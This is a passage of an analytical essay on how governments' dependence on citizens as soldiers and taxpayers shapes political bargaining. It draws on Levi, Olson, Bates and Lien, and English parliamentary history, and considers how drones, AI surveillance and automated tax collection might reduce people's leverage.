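It is weaker evidence about what would happen if governments stopped needing people altogether. Britain and America still needed their citizens' taxes and work after they stopped needing them as conscripts, and they kept the option of calling them up again. After Russia seized Crimea, Lithuania restored conscription in 2015, and Sweden, which had suspended it in 2010, brought it back in 2017. Fifty or sixty years is also a short time, given that Italians took more than a century to lose their standing under Rome.

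The armies that replaced conscripts also still consisted of people, which matters for a different reason.

### Soldiers who refuse

Human soldiers matter in the argument about political power for two reasons. They fight foreign enemies, which gives them something to bargain with, and they can refuse orders to act against people at home, which protects even civilians who have never served. Ending conscription greatly reduced the number of citizens needed to fight, but professional soldiers and police officers can still refuse to fire on a crowd.

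In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within a week. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The government replaced him and sent in other units, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Refusal therefore limits a ruler only when enough people refuse at once, or when the ruler has nobody else to send.

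Rulers have long tried to find soldiers who would obey. According to an account on the website Weapons and Warfare, European monarchs after 1815 preferred long-serving soldiers partly because they were supposedly more willing to shoot radicals. Many officers also thought that Napoleon's huge conscript armies had fought less well than his smaller ones. The LessWrong essay mentions another old method, which is to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they control.

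Ingesson and colleagues found that military coups were no less likely in democracies with conscript armies than in those with professional ones. This does not support the view that conscripts are safer for a democracy because they are closer to the rest of the population. Staging a coup differs from shooting at a crowd, but the result suggests that replacing conscripts with professionals mattered less than one might fear. Replacing professionals with machines could matter far more, because a machine may have no disposition to refuse orders.

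Kulveit and colleagues make this point about automated police and armies, as does the LessWrong essay. Autonomous police would also make repression cheaper and more effective, which would weaken people whose only leverage is the threat of unrest.

Readers of the essay disputed how far this would go. One argued that winning a war is easier than holding a country, and that robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to accept a government. Insurgents can cut off mines, roads and factories, so a ruler still needs some consent unless he is willing to kill or expel the population. Another reader replied that a government whose robots could extract resources and build more robots would need much less from the people living nearby. The answer depends partly on how much violence a government would be willing to use, which better weapons do not determine, and partly on whether the economy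 still needs the people under attack.

### How many troops can drones replace?

The war in Ukraine has shown both how much drones can do and how many people an army still needs. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia in cargo trucks to strike bombers as far away as Siberia. According to *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, Ukrainians had used AI to train the drones to recognize the bombers and their weakest points. The drones flew autonomously at first, and then human pilots took over. The essay concludes that the raid did not change the grinding attrition at the front.

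Ukraine kept looking for soldiers throughout this period. In April 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25, and in February 2025 it began offering large bonuses to volunteers aged 18 to 24. Drones were by then causing a large share of the casualties on both sides, but people still had to fly them, repair them and bring up supplies, and infantry still had to hold the ground. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers, but such operations were rare enough to make the news.

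So far, drones have changed what soldiers do more than they have removed the need for them. Drones may even give some people new leverage. One reader of the LessWrong essay thought much would depend on whether the decisive military unit was a young engineer with a cheap drone or an AI executive with a model that cost billions. If it were the engineer, governments would have a reason to please a large class of skilled young people, much as Athens had to please its rowers. The New Atlantis essay predicts that cheap drones will help rebels and other small groups attack infrastructure and that governments will respond with much more surveillance, which might leave ordinary people less free even as they became more dangerous to their rulers.

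However, the fighting in Ukraine is a poor guide to how soon machines could replace people in controlling a population. Russian and Ukrainian forces jam each other's signals, shoot down each other's drones and adapt within weeks. Demonstrators can do very little of this. A government could therefore still need human soldiers for foreign wars long after it had automated much of its police.

Some of that automation has already happened. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, another LessWrong essay, cites a 2019 Carnegie Endowment index in which at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Watching a population once took many informants and police officers, any of whom might warn a friend or deliberately lose a file. Software can do much of this work with far fewer people, and it can identify a protest's organizers before soldiers have to decide whether to fire on the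 crowd.

The same essay points out that autonomous forces would still need maintenance, supply chains and infrastructure. The people who provided these could refuse to work, as soldiers can refuse to shoot. But there would be fewer of them, and a technician who services a machine in a depot may never learn what it will be ordered to do next.

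## Why do most people pay their taxes, and what do they get in return?

A soldier usually has to refuse an order in front of an officer, but a taxpayer can leave some income off a form, and tax offices check only a small share of forms. Even so, most people in rich countries pay most of what they owe. Margaret Levi set out to explain this in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), using cases from republican Rome to modern Australia.

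Levi's theory treats rulers as predatory, in the technical sense that they try to raise as much revenue as they can, whatever they mean to spend it on. Three things limit how much they raise. The first is their bargaining power relative to the people who have the money. The second is transaction costs, the expense of agreeing on a tax, measuring what people own or earn, and catching those who don't pay. The third is the discount rate, meaning how much less a ruler values a coin next year than a coin today. *A predatory democracy?*, an essay on classical Athens, applies the theory to a democracy, where politicians had to please a poor majority while the rich kept some bargaining power.

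### The three limits in Rome and Britain

Rome stopped collecting direct taxes on Italian land in 167 BC, and by 60 BC it had abolished indirect taxes in Italy too. The provinces paid most of the taxes. Monson (2007) argues in *Rule and Revenue in Egypt and Rome* that this was because Italians had more bargaining power. Rome needed recruits from Italy, and crowds in the capital could riot, so even conservative politicians handed out free grain. People in the provinces lived far apart and belonged to many different nations, so they could hardly resist together.

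The discount rate explains how Rome taxed those provinces. Under the Republic it relied on tax farmers, private contractors who bid at auction for the right to collect taxes, paid the state in advance and kept whatever more they could extract. Levi argues that this suited politicians who could not count on staying in power for long. Suppose a ruler can take 100 talents from a province at once and ruin it, or take 30 a year for as long as he stays in power. If his chance of lasting from one year to the next is q, the steady income is worth 30/(1 − q) to him. That is 300 talents at q = 0.9, so he will look after the province, but only 75 at q = 0.6, so he will take the 100 at once.

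The civil wars after Julius Caesar's death fit this well. His murderers Brutus and Cassius reportedly took ten years' taxes in a single year from the province of Asia, in what is now western Turkey. Mark Antony then took another nine years' worth. Once Augustus had defeated his rivals and could expect to stay in power, local magistrates and officials took over the collection of most direct taxes from the tax farmers, using a regular census to work out who owed what.

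Monson warns that the evidence for these reforms is patchy. Tax farming did not disappear, and a census can help a government raise taxes as well as spread them fairly. He therefore looks at Egypt, where tax records survive on papyrus and broken pottery. In the last two centuries before Rome annexed it in 30 BC, Egypt had a major revolt or civil war at least once a generation, and its officials were notoriously abusive. The tax burden seems to have fallen under stable Roman rule, as Levi would predict. But heavy taxes may also have caused some of the revolts, and the conquest changed much else in Egypt.

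Britain's first income tax shows the effect of transaction costs. William Pitt's government introduced it in 1799 to pay for war with France, and relied heavily on people to declare their own incomes. It raised far less than Pitt had hoped. His successor Henry Addington brought the tax back in 1803, and *Pitt and his taxes* (2010) attributes its success to Addington's improvements. He required many people who paid rent, interest or official salaries to deduct the tax before handing over the money. His tax raised nearly as much as Pitt's at half the rate.

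The economist Mancur Olson had a simpler theory of why a selfish ruler might treat people decently. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), he compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a stationary bandit, who stays and robs the same people every year. The stationary bandit takes only part of their income, so that they keep working, and spends some of it on order and public works. If he takes a third of everything produced, he gains from any project that adds more than three coins of output for each coin he spends. Olson agreed with Levi that a bandit who expects to lose power soon will go back to taking everything, but Olson's bandit, unlike Levi's ruler, never needs his subjects' agreement.

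Both theories may go wrong in assuming that rulers want revenue above all. In *Interrogations #3 with EOW comments* (2002), a set of notes from a sociology seminar with replies by Erik Olin Wright, César Rodríguez objects that rulers mainly want to stay in power. That often takes money, but a leader who depends on the support of the rich may do better by taxing them less, as Rodríguez thinks Margaret Thatcher and George W. Bush did. Levi could answer that the supporters' bargaining power had reduced what these leaders could raise. Rodríguez finds this strained, because both leaders had campaigned on lower taxes and nobody had to force them.

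### Choosing to pay, under threat of a penalty

Levi calls it quasi-voluntary compliance when people choose to pay their taxes but the government punishes those it catches not paying.

It is not obvious why anyone would make that choice. A shopkeeper's own tax is too small to affect the roads and courts, so he can use them whether or not he pays. Levi argues, much as she later did about conscripts, that people feel obliged to pay if the government keeps its side of the bargain and others do their share. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (2019), she writes that a government is trustworthy in this sense if it keeps its promises, follows procedures that are fair by the standards of the time and place, and can and will punish people who try to get the benefits for free.

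Suppose the shopkeeper owes 1,000 pounds. If he cheats, the tax office has a 5 per cent chance of catching him, and would then make him pay the tax and a fine of the same size, 2,000 pounds in all. Cheating would cost him 100 pounds on average, while paying the tax would cost him 1,000. If he cared only about money he would cheat, and the chance of catching him would have to reach 50 per cent before he stopped.

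Now suppose that cheating on a government that keeps its word, among neighbours who all pay, would trouble him as much as losing 1,200 pounds. He is not sure that either condition holds. Let g be his confidence that the government will deliver, and h the share of other people he believes are paying. He pays if

100 + 1,200 × g × h ≥ 1,000.

With g and h both at 0.9, the left side comes to 1,072 and the shopkeeper pays. If he hears that many of his neighbours are cheating and h drops to 0.7, the left side falls to 856 and he cheats too. To make him pay, the tax office would then have to raise its chance of catching him from 5 to about 12 per cent. The formula is not Levi's, but it illustrates why she thinks penalties matter even when they are too small to frighten anyone. By punishing neighbours who cheat, the government raises h and persuades the shopkeeper that he is not the only one paying.

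Compliance can therefore spread or collapse, since each person who cheats gives the next a reason to cheat. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) describe the favourable case, where people who think a government legitimate obey it more willingly, so it spends less on monitoring and coercion. Levi calls this a virtuous circle, because the money saved and raised can pay for better services. In her 2019 chapter, she adds that people who consider a government both legitimate and trustworthy will pay even without assurance that others do. In the example, h would drop out of the sum.

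In the 1780s Pitt put new taxes on servants, horses and carriages, which fell mostly on the well-off. According to the UK Parliament, he won support for them by cracking down on revenue fraud and cutting the cost of administration. Annual revenue rose from 12.7 million pounds in 1783 to 18.6 million in 1792, though growing trade must have contributed.

The evidence from surveys is more mixed. Levi, Sacks and Tyler found signs of the virtuous circle in African survey data, but they could measure only whether people said they were willing to pay, not whether they did. Levi also reports research in which badly served rural people often trusted their government more than people who had fairly good services. Their expectations mattered more than the services they received. So providing schools and clinics doesn't guarantee compliance, and a government may lose trust by raising hopes it cannot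 meet. Surveys also can't easily show whether trust or payment comes first, which is one reason later researchers turned to field experiments.

The idea also doesn't fit every period. The political scientist Boucoyannis (2015) argues in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* that taxpayers in medieval England had much less choice than the term suggests. Most of the money went to the king's private purposes, such as wars over family lands, and the crown was strong enough to compel people to pay.

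### Employers who report to the tax office

Trust may also matter less today than Levi thinks. A 2012 study by the US tax authority estimated that Americans evaded tax on 56 per cent of income when employers, banks and others reported little or nothing about it, but on less than 5 per cent when there was substantial reporting. Self-employed people may differ from wage-earners in other ways, but they live under the same government, and they are unlikely to trust it so much less.

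Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, base their explanation on such figures, using tax data from fourteen rich countries, most of it going back a century or more. By the late twentieth century these governments took 35 to 50 per cent of national income, up from 10 per cent or less in Schumpeter's day. All of the growth came from taxes that somebody other than the taxpayer keeps a record of, such as income tax and value-added tax. The rise was sudden in Britain around the world wars, but smooth in neutral Sweden.

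An employer and its workers could still agree to report lower wages and share the savings. Kleven and colleagues argue that this becomes impossible in a large firm. Suppose everyone in the firm knows the true accounts, and each has a small chance ε of revealing them, through a quarrel, a mistake or a bad conscience. With N employees, the chance that nobody does is (1 − ε)^N. If the fine is θ times the evaded tax, cheating doesn't pay once

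(1 − ε)^N ≤ θ/(1 + θ).

If the fine equals the tax, as in the shopkeeper's case, a firm will report honestly only when its risk of being exposed is above 50 per cent. If each employee has a 1 per cent chance of talking, a firm of ten faces a risk of about 10 per cent and will cheat. A firm of 69 faces a risk of just over 50 per cent and will report honestly. The shopkeeper would have paid at the same level of risk, but here the tax office doesn't need random audits to reach it. The employees need not trust the government or think that anyone else is paying.

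Levi's best reply is that governments first had to get this information, and had to bargain for it. When Pitt proposed his income tax, the City of London's common council accepted the principle of taxing income in wartime but protested against an "inquisitorial power unknown in this country". Merchants lived on credit and feared what lenders might learn about them. *The Failure of the First Income Tax* (Cousins 2018) explains that they had great influence in Parliament and won a secret procedure. Only special commercial commissioners, who had little power to challenge the merchants' declarations, could see them. The tax office therefore lacked information about commercial income, and the government collected 27 per cent of what it had predicted from that income, compared with 81 per cent of what it had predicted from everything else. Cousins denies that poor forecasting explains most of the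 gap.

Later governments collected more of the tax they asked for. In *Why Do Developing Countries Tax So Little?*, Besley and Persson (2014) found that the share of countries in their sample where employers withheld income tax from wages doubled during the Second World War, when governments had an unusually good case for raising taxes. They also compared about a hundred countries and found that those with stronger limits on the executive raised more tax. The difference between countries with the weakest and strongest limits was 21 per cent of national income, or 8 per cent after allowing for wealth, past wars, corruption and other differences. Besley and Persson warn that this does not show cause and effect, since countries that do well on one such measure tend to do well on the rest. But it is consistent with Levi's view that people pay more tax to a government they can restrain.

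Trust in government may also affect the model through the chance that an employee reveals false accounts. One reason an employee might do so is moral disapproval, and people who regard their government as a thief will feel less of it. If the chance that each employee talks falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, a firm needs 693 employees instead of 69 before honest reporting is more profitable than cheating.

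Kleven and colleagues are probably right about ordinary wage-earners, who have little chance to cheat and so little power to refuse. Levi's theory better explains the political decision to have employers withhold tax from wages. But even that decision does not always require consent, since China has employers withhold income tax without holding competitive national elections.

### A tax office with AI

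Tax offices already use AI to find people who owe money. In 2022 the French authorities announced that software had spotted more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in aerial photographs. In 2023 the US tax authority said it would use AI to help choose which large partnerships to audit. In Levi's terms, such tools lower transaction costs, which makes the consent of ordinary taxpayers less valuable.

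Imagine a country with a million shopkeepers like the one above, where each audit costs 200 pounds. If they trust the government and one another, it needs to audit only 5 per cent of them, at a cost of 10 million pounds a year. If they don't, it has to audit half of them, which costs 100 million. Their trust saves the government 90 million pounds a year, and a sensible ruler would give up a good deal to keep it. If AI cuts the cost of an audit to 2 pounds, their trust saves only 900,000 pounds a year. Cheaper audits would also help a trusted government, because catching evaders reassures everyone else, but an untrusted one would gain more.

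Even when a government knows who owes a tax, people may still defeat the tax by refusing openly and together. Britain introduced the poll tax, a flat local tax on adults, in 1990, and councils had registers of who owed it. Millions of people refused or failed to pay anyway, the courts filled up with cases, and the government replaced the tax in 1993.

Automated assessment could remove much of that option. Denmark already sends people tax returns filled in with information from their employers. If a system worked out every tax and took the money directly from wages or bank accounts, people would have no return to fill in and no payment to withhold. Quasi-voluntary compliance requires a choice, so Levi's theory again implies that the government would need less consent from each taxpayer once the system was running. It would need consent most while setting the system up, when employers, banks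 and voters could still object.

Automation can also turn people against a government. The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used an algorithm to score claims for risk and wrongly treated more than 20,000 families as frauds. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Levi would expect unfair treatment to reduce compliance, but these parents could hardly hurt the tax authority by withholding money, since many of them were being told to repay benefits. They got redress largely through journalists, courts and members of parliament. Where those institutions are weaker, a government could have ignored them more easily.

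The effect on the discount rate is less clear. A ruler whose automated police kept him safe could expect to stay in power for a long time, and on Levi's theory would avoid ruining his sources of income. That would give him reason to tax people moderately if his income still came from their work and businesses, but to look after data centres if it came mainly from those.

A state that got its revenue from a few very large taxpayers would need more consent, but only from them. If five equal firms paid all the tax, the state would lose a fifth of its revenue when one refused, whereas it loses almost nothing when one shopkeeper in a million does. Five firms can also watch one another closely, and each could refuse to pay unless its rivals had paid.

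Such firms might be hard to check as well. Today's leading AI companies employ thousands of people, but a company that had automated most of its own work might employ very few. With 20 employees and the same 1 per cent chance that each talks, the risk of exposure is only about 18 per cent, too low to deter evasion. Kleven and colleagues note that large firms already evade tax mostly through schemes that only a few accountants understand. The government could demand direct access to a company's records and have its own AI read them, but this might not work if it rented that AI from the company it was inspecting. Even a government with perfect information might collect less tax if the firm could move its income to another country.

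## Why do owners of movable wealth strike better bargains?

A company that can move its profits abroad is in much the same position as a medieval wool merchant. A landowner's fields stayed where the king's officers could find them, but a merchant could hide his stock, sell it, or ship it to a port where the king had no officers. Asset mobility is how easily owners can do such things when a ruler taxes their wealth. In *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government*, Bates and Lien (1985) modeled why mobility should bring political influence, with the rise of parliaments in Western Europe in mind.

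Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Government Responsiveness*, counts any opportunity to withhold money, votes or military service from a government as exit in Hirschman's sense, even if nobody leaves the country. A farmer might switch to a crop that the tax collector doesn't count, and a trader might buy gold and bury it. But the threat to withhold support has to be credible, which according to Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, means that people can carry it out without ending up worse off than if they had cooperated. A shipowner with a buyer in the next port can make such a threat, but a farmer who would have to burn his own harvest can't.

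### Trading policy for revenue

In Bates and Lien's theory, the government wants revenue and chooses both what to tax and what policies to follow. Owners of different kinds of property decide how much of it to leave where the government can tax it, and they consider the policies as well as the tax. The government can therefore persuade them to leave more by taxing less or by doing something they want, such as sending warships to protect merchant convoys. If the warships cost less than the extra tax that merchants then pay, the government has more money overall.

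Bates and Lien conclude that a government may do well to defer to the policy preferences of the people it wants to tax, and that such bargains may be better for those people the more mobile their assets are. These bargains don't require loyalty or the threat of revolt. The model uses ordinary economic tools to examine how particular groups of owners come to control what governments do, a theme from Marxist writing. Bates and Lien also apply it to developing countries and to cities, where a mayor has the same problem with a factory owner who could move to the next town.

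It is less obvious why the two sides would bargain through an assembly. Suppose a thousand merchants want a convoy for the same sea route. No merchant has much reason to pay for it if the others will, and a king would not change his naval policy for one merchant who provides a thousandth of the revenue. An agreement that binds all of them gets the merchants a convoy that none could have bought alone, while the king gets more money and avoids a thousand negotiations.

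A king might still prefer to deal with owners separately, because owners who met to approve a tax could join together to refuse it. The French crown avoided that risk when it sold privileges to individual towns and guilds. A ruler would therefore have most reason to accept an assembly when the extra revenue was large compared with the control he gave up.

### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration, and are not Bates and Lien's own model. Let B be the amount of property that would be available if there were no tax and no concession. The ruler takes a share t of it in tax, and offers a policy that is worth p to owners for each unit of property. The amount they leave within his reach is

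B(1 − t + p)^e.

The expression in brackets is what an owner gets from each unit after tax, including the value of the policy. The exponent e is the elasticity, which measures how strongly the amount of property responds to what owners get. If the ruler takes half and concedes nothing, the tax base shrinks by about 16 per cent when e is 0.25, but by 87.5 per cent when e is 3. Farmland is closer to the first case and a merchant's stock to the second.

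Revenue is the tax rate times the base. It rises with the tax rate at first and then falls, because so much property disappears. The peak comes at

t = (1 + p)/(1 + e).

For two bases that would each be worth 100 without a tax, and a concession worth 0.1, this gives:

| | Land (e = 0.25) | Trade (e = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best tax rate without the concession | 80% | 25% |
| Revenue without the concession | 53.5 | 10.5 |
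| Best tax rate with the concession | 88% | 27.5% |
| Revenue with the concession | 60.3 | 15.4 |
| Rise in revenue | 13% | 46% |
| Share of the concession's value that owners keep | 20% | 75% |

The landowners get a policy they like but lose most of its value to higher taxes, because they can't move their land out of the ruler's reach. If the ruler taxed away most of the merchants' gain too, he would drive away the trade he had just attracted, so he has to let them keep three-quarters of the benefit.

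In absolute terms, however, the ruler gains 6.8 by pleasing the landowners and only 4.9 by pleasing the merchants. If he could make only one concession, he would gain more by pleasing the landowners, unless the trade base was at least 1.4 times as large as the land base. A very mobile group with little wealth may therefore get less attention than its elasticity suggests.

That comparison assumes that the ruler can take 88 per cent of what land yields, which hardly any early modern ruler could. Suppose instead that custom or a shortage of officials keeps both tax rates at 25 per cent. The concession to landowners then brings in only 0.7 more, since nearly all the land was already being taxed, while the same concession to merchants brings in 4.8 more. So owners of movable wealth have the most influence over a ruler who can't raise taxes on everyone else.

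Owners also have to believe the promise. If merchants see an even chance that the ruler will drop the policy once their goods are in port, the concession is worth only 0.05 to them, and revenue from trade rises by 22 per cent instead of 46. This gives a ruler a reason to hand over some actual control, for instance to a parliament that can cut off his money if he breaks his word.

But merchants may need such a guarantee less than landowners do. A merchant whom the king cheats can take next year's cargo elsewhere, whereas a landowner who has spent ten years draining a marsh can't move the land. Hirschman worried that people who can leave easily will have little reason to stay and complain. Likewise, the owners who can leave most easily might get the policies they want without ever asking for a seat in an assembly. The model explains their influence over policy better than it explains parliaments.

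### Influence for some owners

Bates and Lien say their analysis helps explain the limits of political democracy as well as its origins, since the people who gain control are specific parts of the private sector. In the example, land yields five times as much revenue as trade, yet its owners keep much less of any benefit they are offered. Paying a lot of tax does not by itself bring influence. A peasant with nowhere else to sell his grain may pay the highest rate and get nothing in return. Michael Ross later tested the wider claim that taxation leads to representation on modern governments.

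Owners' demands also depend on how many of them the ruler has to please. Wiens points out that a ruler who needs only a few supporters can satisfy them most cheaply with private benefits, such as a monopoly or a chance to profit from corruption. If he needs many, it is cheaper to provide something that helps everyone, such as honest courts. Three bankers with very mobile money might therefore extract a great deal from a government without improving anyone else's life.

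Private bargains of this kind exist in democracies too. In 2016 the European Commission found that rulings by the Irish tax authorities had let Apple pay an effective tax rate of 1 per cent on its European profits in 2003 and 0.005 per cent in 2014. Irish shopkeepers, who could not easily book their sales in another country, had no such rulings. Ireland and Apple contested the Commission's finding, but the EU's highest court upheld it in 2024 and Apple had to pay about 13 billion euros.

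Boucoyannis doubts that holders of mobile capital mattered much when parliaments began. In a poor agricultural economy, she argues, the nobles had the most resources and the power to stand up to a king, and holders of mobile capital had neither. Where a ruler taxed his nobles effectively, as in England, they had a reason to support the assembly that dealt with taxes. In much of continental Europe, rulers were left to negotiate only with towns and other local communities, and the assemblies there were too weak to survive. If she is right, the groups with the most movable wealth were often represented in the assemblies that failed.

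The English wool trade partly supports her. In 1294 Edward I raised the duty on exported wool to 40 shillings a sack, about six times the old rate, with the merchants' agreement. Their mobility helped the merchants recover much of the cost by paying less for wool, so the burden fell heavily on the landed classes who owned the sheep. These landowners protested, and in 1297 the king promised not to take the duty again without general consent.

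This shows that elasticity was a poor guide to who would demand representation in medieval England. It doesn't refute the arithmetic, in which a large land base can outweigh a small mobile one. The nobles also had armed followers, a kind of leverage that Bates and Lien's model does not include.

### Mobile capital and the vote

In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix connects mobility to democracy differently. He argues that the rich resist giving poor people the vote because they expect to pay for it in taxes. The rich have less to fear if they can move their wealth abroad, because even a government elected by the poor will have to keep taxes on capital low. In the example above, voters who wanted as much revenue as possible could take 80 per cent from land but only 25 per cent from trade.

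On this theory, mobility makes a wide franchise more likely by limiting what the new voters can achieve. A country could gain representation this way while its government remained unable to provide the redistribution poorer citizens had hoped for. Bates and Lien's theory does not require mobility to widen the franchise.

Silve (2015), in *Democratic spillovers*, asks why Latin American parliaments often failed to gain the power that England's had won, even though capital became more mobile in Latin America in the second half of the twentieth century, as it had in seventeenth-century England. Silve argues that the early European assemblies mirrored the distribution of wealth, so the owners of mobile capital could expect to control them. A Latin American congress elected by the whole population would have represented mostly people without capital, so owners distrusted it and sought informal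 ties with governments instead.

In Silve's account, owners of movable wealth got much of what they wanted. Taxes on capital fell, and governments protected property and enforced contracts better. Other reforms, such as free trade agreements and the removal of controls on moving money abroad, mainly suited established firms and multinationals. The close ties between large owners and governments strengthened autocratic rule.

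Chile after the 1973 coup is a clear example. The military government closed Congress and outlawed political parties, and in 1974 it introduced a law that let foreign investors sign contracts fixing their tax rate for years ahead. These contracts were tax bargains, and Chileans had no elected representatives to object to them until 1990.

Silve then uses a formal model to show when mobility helps people without power and when it hurts them. In the model, a ruling elite sets a tax, which includes bribes and seizures of property, and shares the proceeds. Anyone who can afford to enter politics can join the elite. If ordinary people can take their work or savings abroad, the elite has to take less from them, so they grow richer and more of them may be able to afford to join. If only the elite can move its wealth, it raises the tax, because its own money is safe in another country. Well-governed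 democracies unintentionally make this easier by providing a secure place to keep the money.

Silve credits the political scientist James Mahon with the underlying point that owners of movable wealth who are outside the government may use their power to gain a share in it, but those who already have close ties to it have no reason to want anyone else let in. Movable wealth can therefore widen representation in one country and help to block it in another.

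Silve uses the Latin American comparison to motivate the model and does not test it statistically. The comparison also fits the 1960s and 1970s better than the years that followed. During the 1980s, elected governments replaced most of the region's military ones while large amounts of capital were leaving several of these countries. The debt crisis had discredited many of the military governments, so it is hard to say whether the outflow helped to bring them down or was another symptom of the crisis.

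Ghana's cocoa farmers come closer to Silve's case of mobile ordinary people. They couldn't move their trees, but they could stop replanting or smuggle the beans into Côte d'Ivoire, where buyers paid more than Ghana's state marketing board. Ghana's official output fell from more than 500,000 tonnes in the mid-1960s to about 160,000 in 1983. An unelected military government then began to raise the price it paid farmers. Smuggling doesn't fully explain the change, because drought and bush fires had caused part of the fall and foreign lenders were also pressing for higher prices. Still, exit helped the farmers obtain a better policy nine years before they could vote in a competitive national election.

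### Does every government depend on investors?

Owners can also reduce what a government gets without moving their money, by not investing it. They don't need to organize, because each can decide separately that a new factory isn't worth building. Many writers, Marxist and otherwise, have concluded that any government in a capitalist economy must therefore look after the owners of productive wealth, whoever wins the elections. Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, examined this theory with a formal model and found it wrong in one sense and right in another.

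They found that, with suitable taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment. The government can achieve this by taxing what owners take out of their businesses but not what they reinvest. Suppose a firm has made a profit of 100, and the tax on withdrawals is 50 per cent. If the owner withdraws the profit now, he has 50 to spend. If he invests it for a year at 10 per cent, he can withdraw 110 and keep 55. Waiting earns him 10 per cent, just as it would with no tax, so he has no less reason to invest, and the government still collects half of whatever he withdraws.

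An owner who hears this year that the tax will start next year can withdraw his 100 now and keep all of it, or invest it and end up with 55, so he withdraws it. Przeworski and Wallerstein conclude that governments may depend on investors in this dynamic sense, since a policy that would not reduce investment once in force can reduce it while people are waiting for it. A government that has to announce its plans, win an election and pass a law gives owners plenty of time to withdraw their money.

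François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981 on a programme that included nationalizing banks and large firms and taxing wealth, and investors began moving money out of the country before he had carried out any of it. His government tightened controls on taking money abroad, devalued the franc three times and turned to austerity in March 1983. High American interest rates and a growing trade deficit also put pressure on the franc, so investors' fear of the programme explains only part of the retreat.

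The tax on withdrawals also works only if the owner has to pay it wherever he spends the money. If he can withdraw his profits through a company in a country with no such tax, he keeps the full 110. An owner's bargaining power therefore depends on other governments as much as on his own, just as Chinese peasants and scholars had more bargaining power when they could move to a rival kingdom.

Governments can reduce that power by acting together. In 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies, so that a company moving its profits to a tax haven would owe the difference somewhere else. Such an agreement lowers e in the algebra, and so lowers the share of any concession that mobile owners can keep. It would matter for AI companies to the extent that their profits are easier to move than their data centres.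 But in June 2025 the G7 countries agreed, under pressure from the United States, to exempt American-owned groups from the main parts of the scheme. Those companies' greatest advantage in that negotiation was the support of a powerful home government, and they had no need to leave the country.

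## Did parliaments grow out of bargains over taxes?

Bates and Lien had in mind a familiar account of Western European history, in which kings paid parliaments for each tax with a concession. England is the usual example, because its Parliament goes back to the thirteenth century and eventually became stronger than the king. Some English taxes clearly were part of an exchange:

| Year | What the king received | What he gave |
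|---|---|---|
| 1225 | A fifteenth of the value of people's movable goods, about £40,000 | A new version of Magna Carta, the charter of liberties |
| 1290 | About £110,000, the largest tax of Edward I's reign | The expulsion of the Jews from England |
| 1297 | A ninth of movable goods | A promise to seek common consent to future taxes |
| 1340 | A ninth of the corn, wool and lambs produced over two years | A law against new taxes without Parliament's consent |
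| 1628 | Five taxes called subsidies, about £275,000 in all | The Petition of Right, against taxation without consent and imprisonment without stated cause |
| 1660 | A tax on drink worth about £100,000 a year | The end of most feudal dues from landowners |

Taxpayers got less out of these exchanges than the table suggests. Rebel barons forced the first Magna Carta on King John in 1215, but only two of its sixty-three articles restricted taxation, and later versions left both out. Boucoyannis notes that by 1400 Parliament had responded to demands for taxes by asking the king forty times to reconfirm the charter, so taxpayers were mostly buying a promise that he or his ancestors had already made and broken. Edward I gave up the extra wool duty in 1297, but it was back in 1303. He did expel England's Jews within months of the 1290 bargain, in which they had no part, but this cost him almost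 nothing because royal taxes had already ruined them.

In the seventeenth century several kings tried to rule without Parliament. Charles I accepted the Petition of Right in 1628 and stopped calling Parliament a year later. For eleven years he relied on customs duties and ship money, a levy for the navy that he extended from the ports to the whole country, until a war with the Scots left him short of funds. His son Charles II dismissed his last Parliament in 1681. Rising customs receipts and a subsidy from Louis XIV of France supported him until he died in 1685.

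James II's only Parliament voted him taxes for life. As trade grew, these taxes soon brought in about £2 million a year, and James sent the members home after six months. The House of Commons remembered this in 1690, when it granted the customs duties to William III and Mary II for only four years. One member, Sir Joseph Williamson, observed that when princes had not needed money, they had not needed Parliament. Parliament has met every year since 1689. The shorter grant was not the only reason it kept meeting, since William also had an expensive war with France to pay for. But these reigns are good evidence that a king's need for money affected whether Parliament met.

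### Were the promises more believable after 1688?

A king who broke promises to taxpayers could also break them to lenders. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more than £1 million that he owed, mostly to London bankers. The economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which William replaced James, largely solved this problem. Parliament now controlled taxation and had shown that it could remove a king, and its members had property of their own to protect. Lenders could therefore trust a promise to repay much more than before. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in 1739.

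Later researchers dispute how much the revolution changed. The economic historian Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in the returns private investors earned on land and other property, which suggests English property was already fairly secure. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and rose and fell with its wars. The political scientist David Stasavage thinks the government's promise to repay was believable mainly when the Whigs, the party closest to the lenders, were in power. The government did borrow far more than before, but probably no single constitutional change explains why lenders trusted it.

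North and Weingast's theory also can't explain where Parliament came from, since Parliament was over four hundred years old by 1688, but it does explain what a king could gain from accepting a parliament. *The rise and decline of European parliaments, 1188–1789* (Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker, 2012) cites Mark Dincecco's estimates that, after 1650, governments that came under parliamentary control raised about 60 per cent more tax per head, while those that centralized their tax systems raised only 20 to 25 per cent more.

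### Silver and permanent taxes

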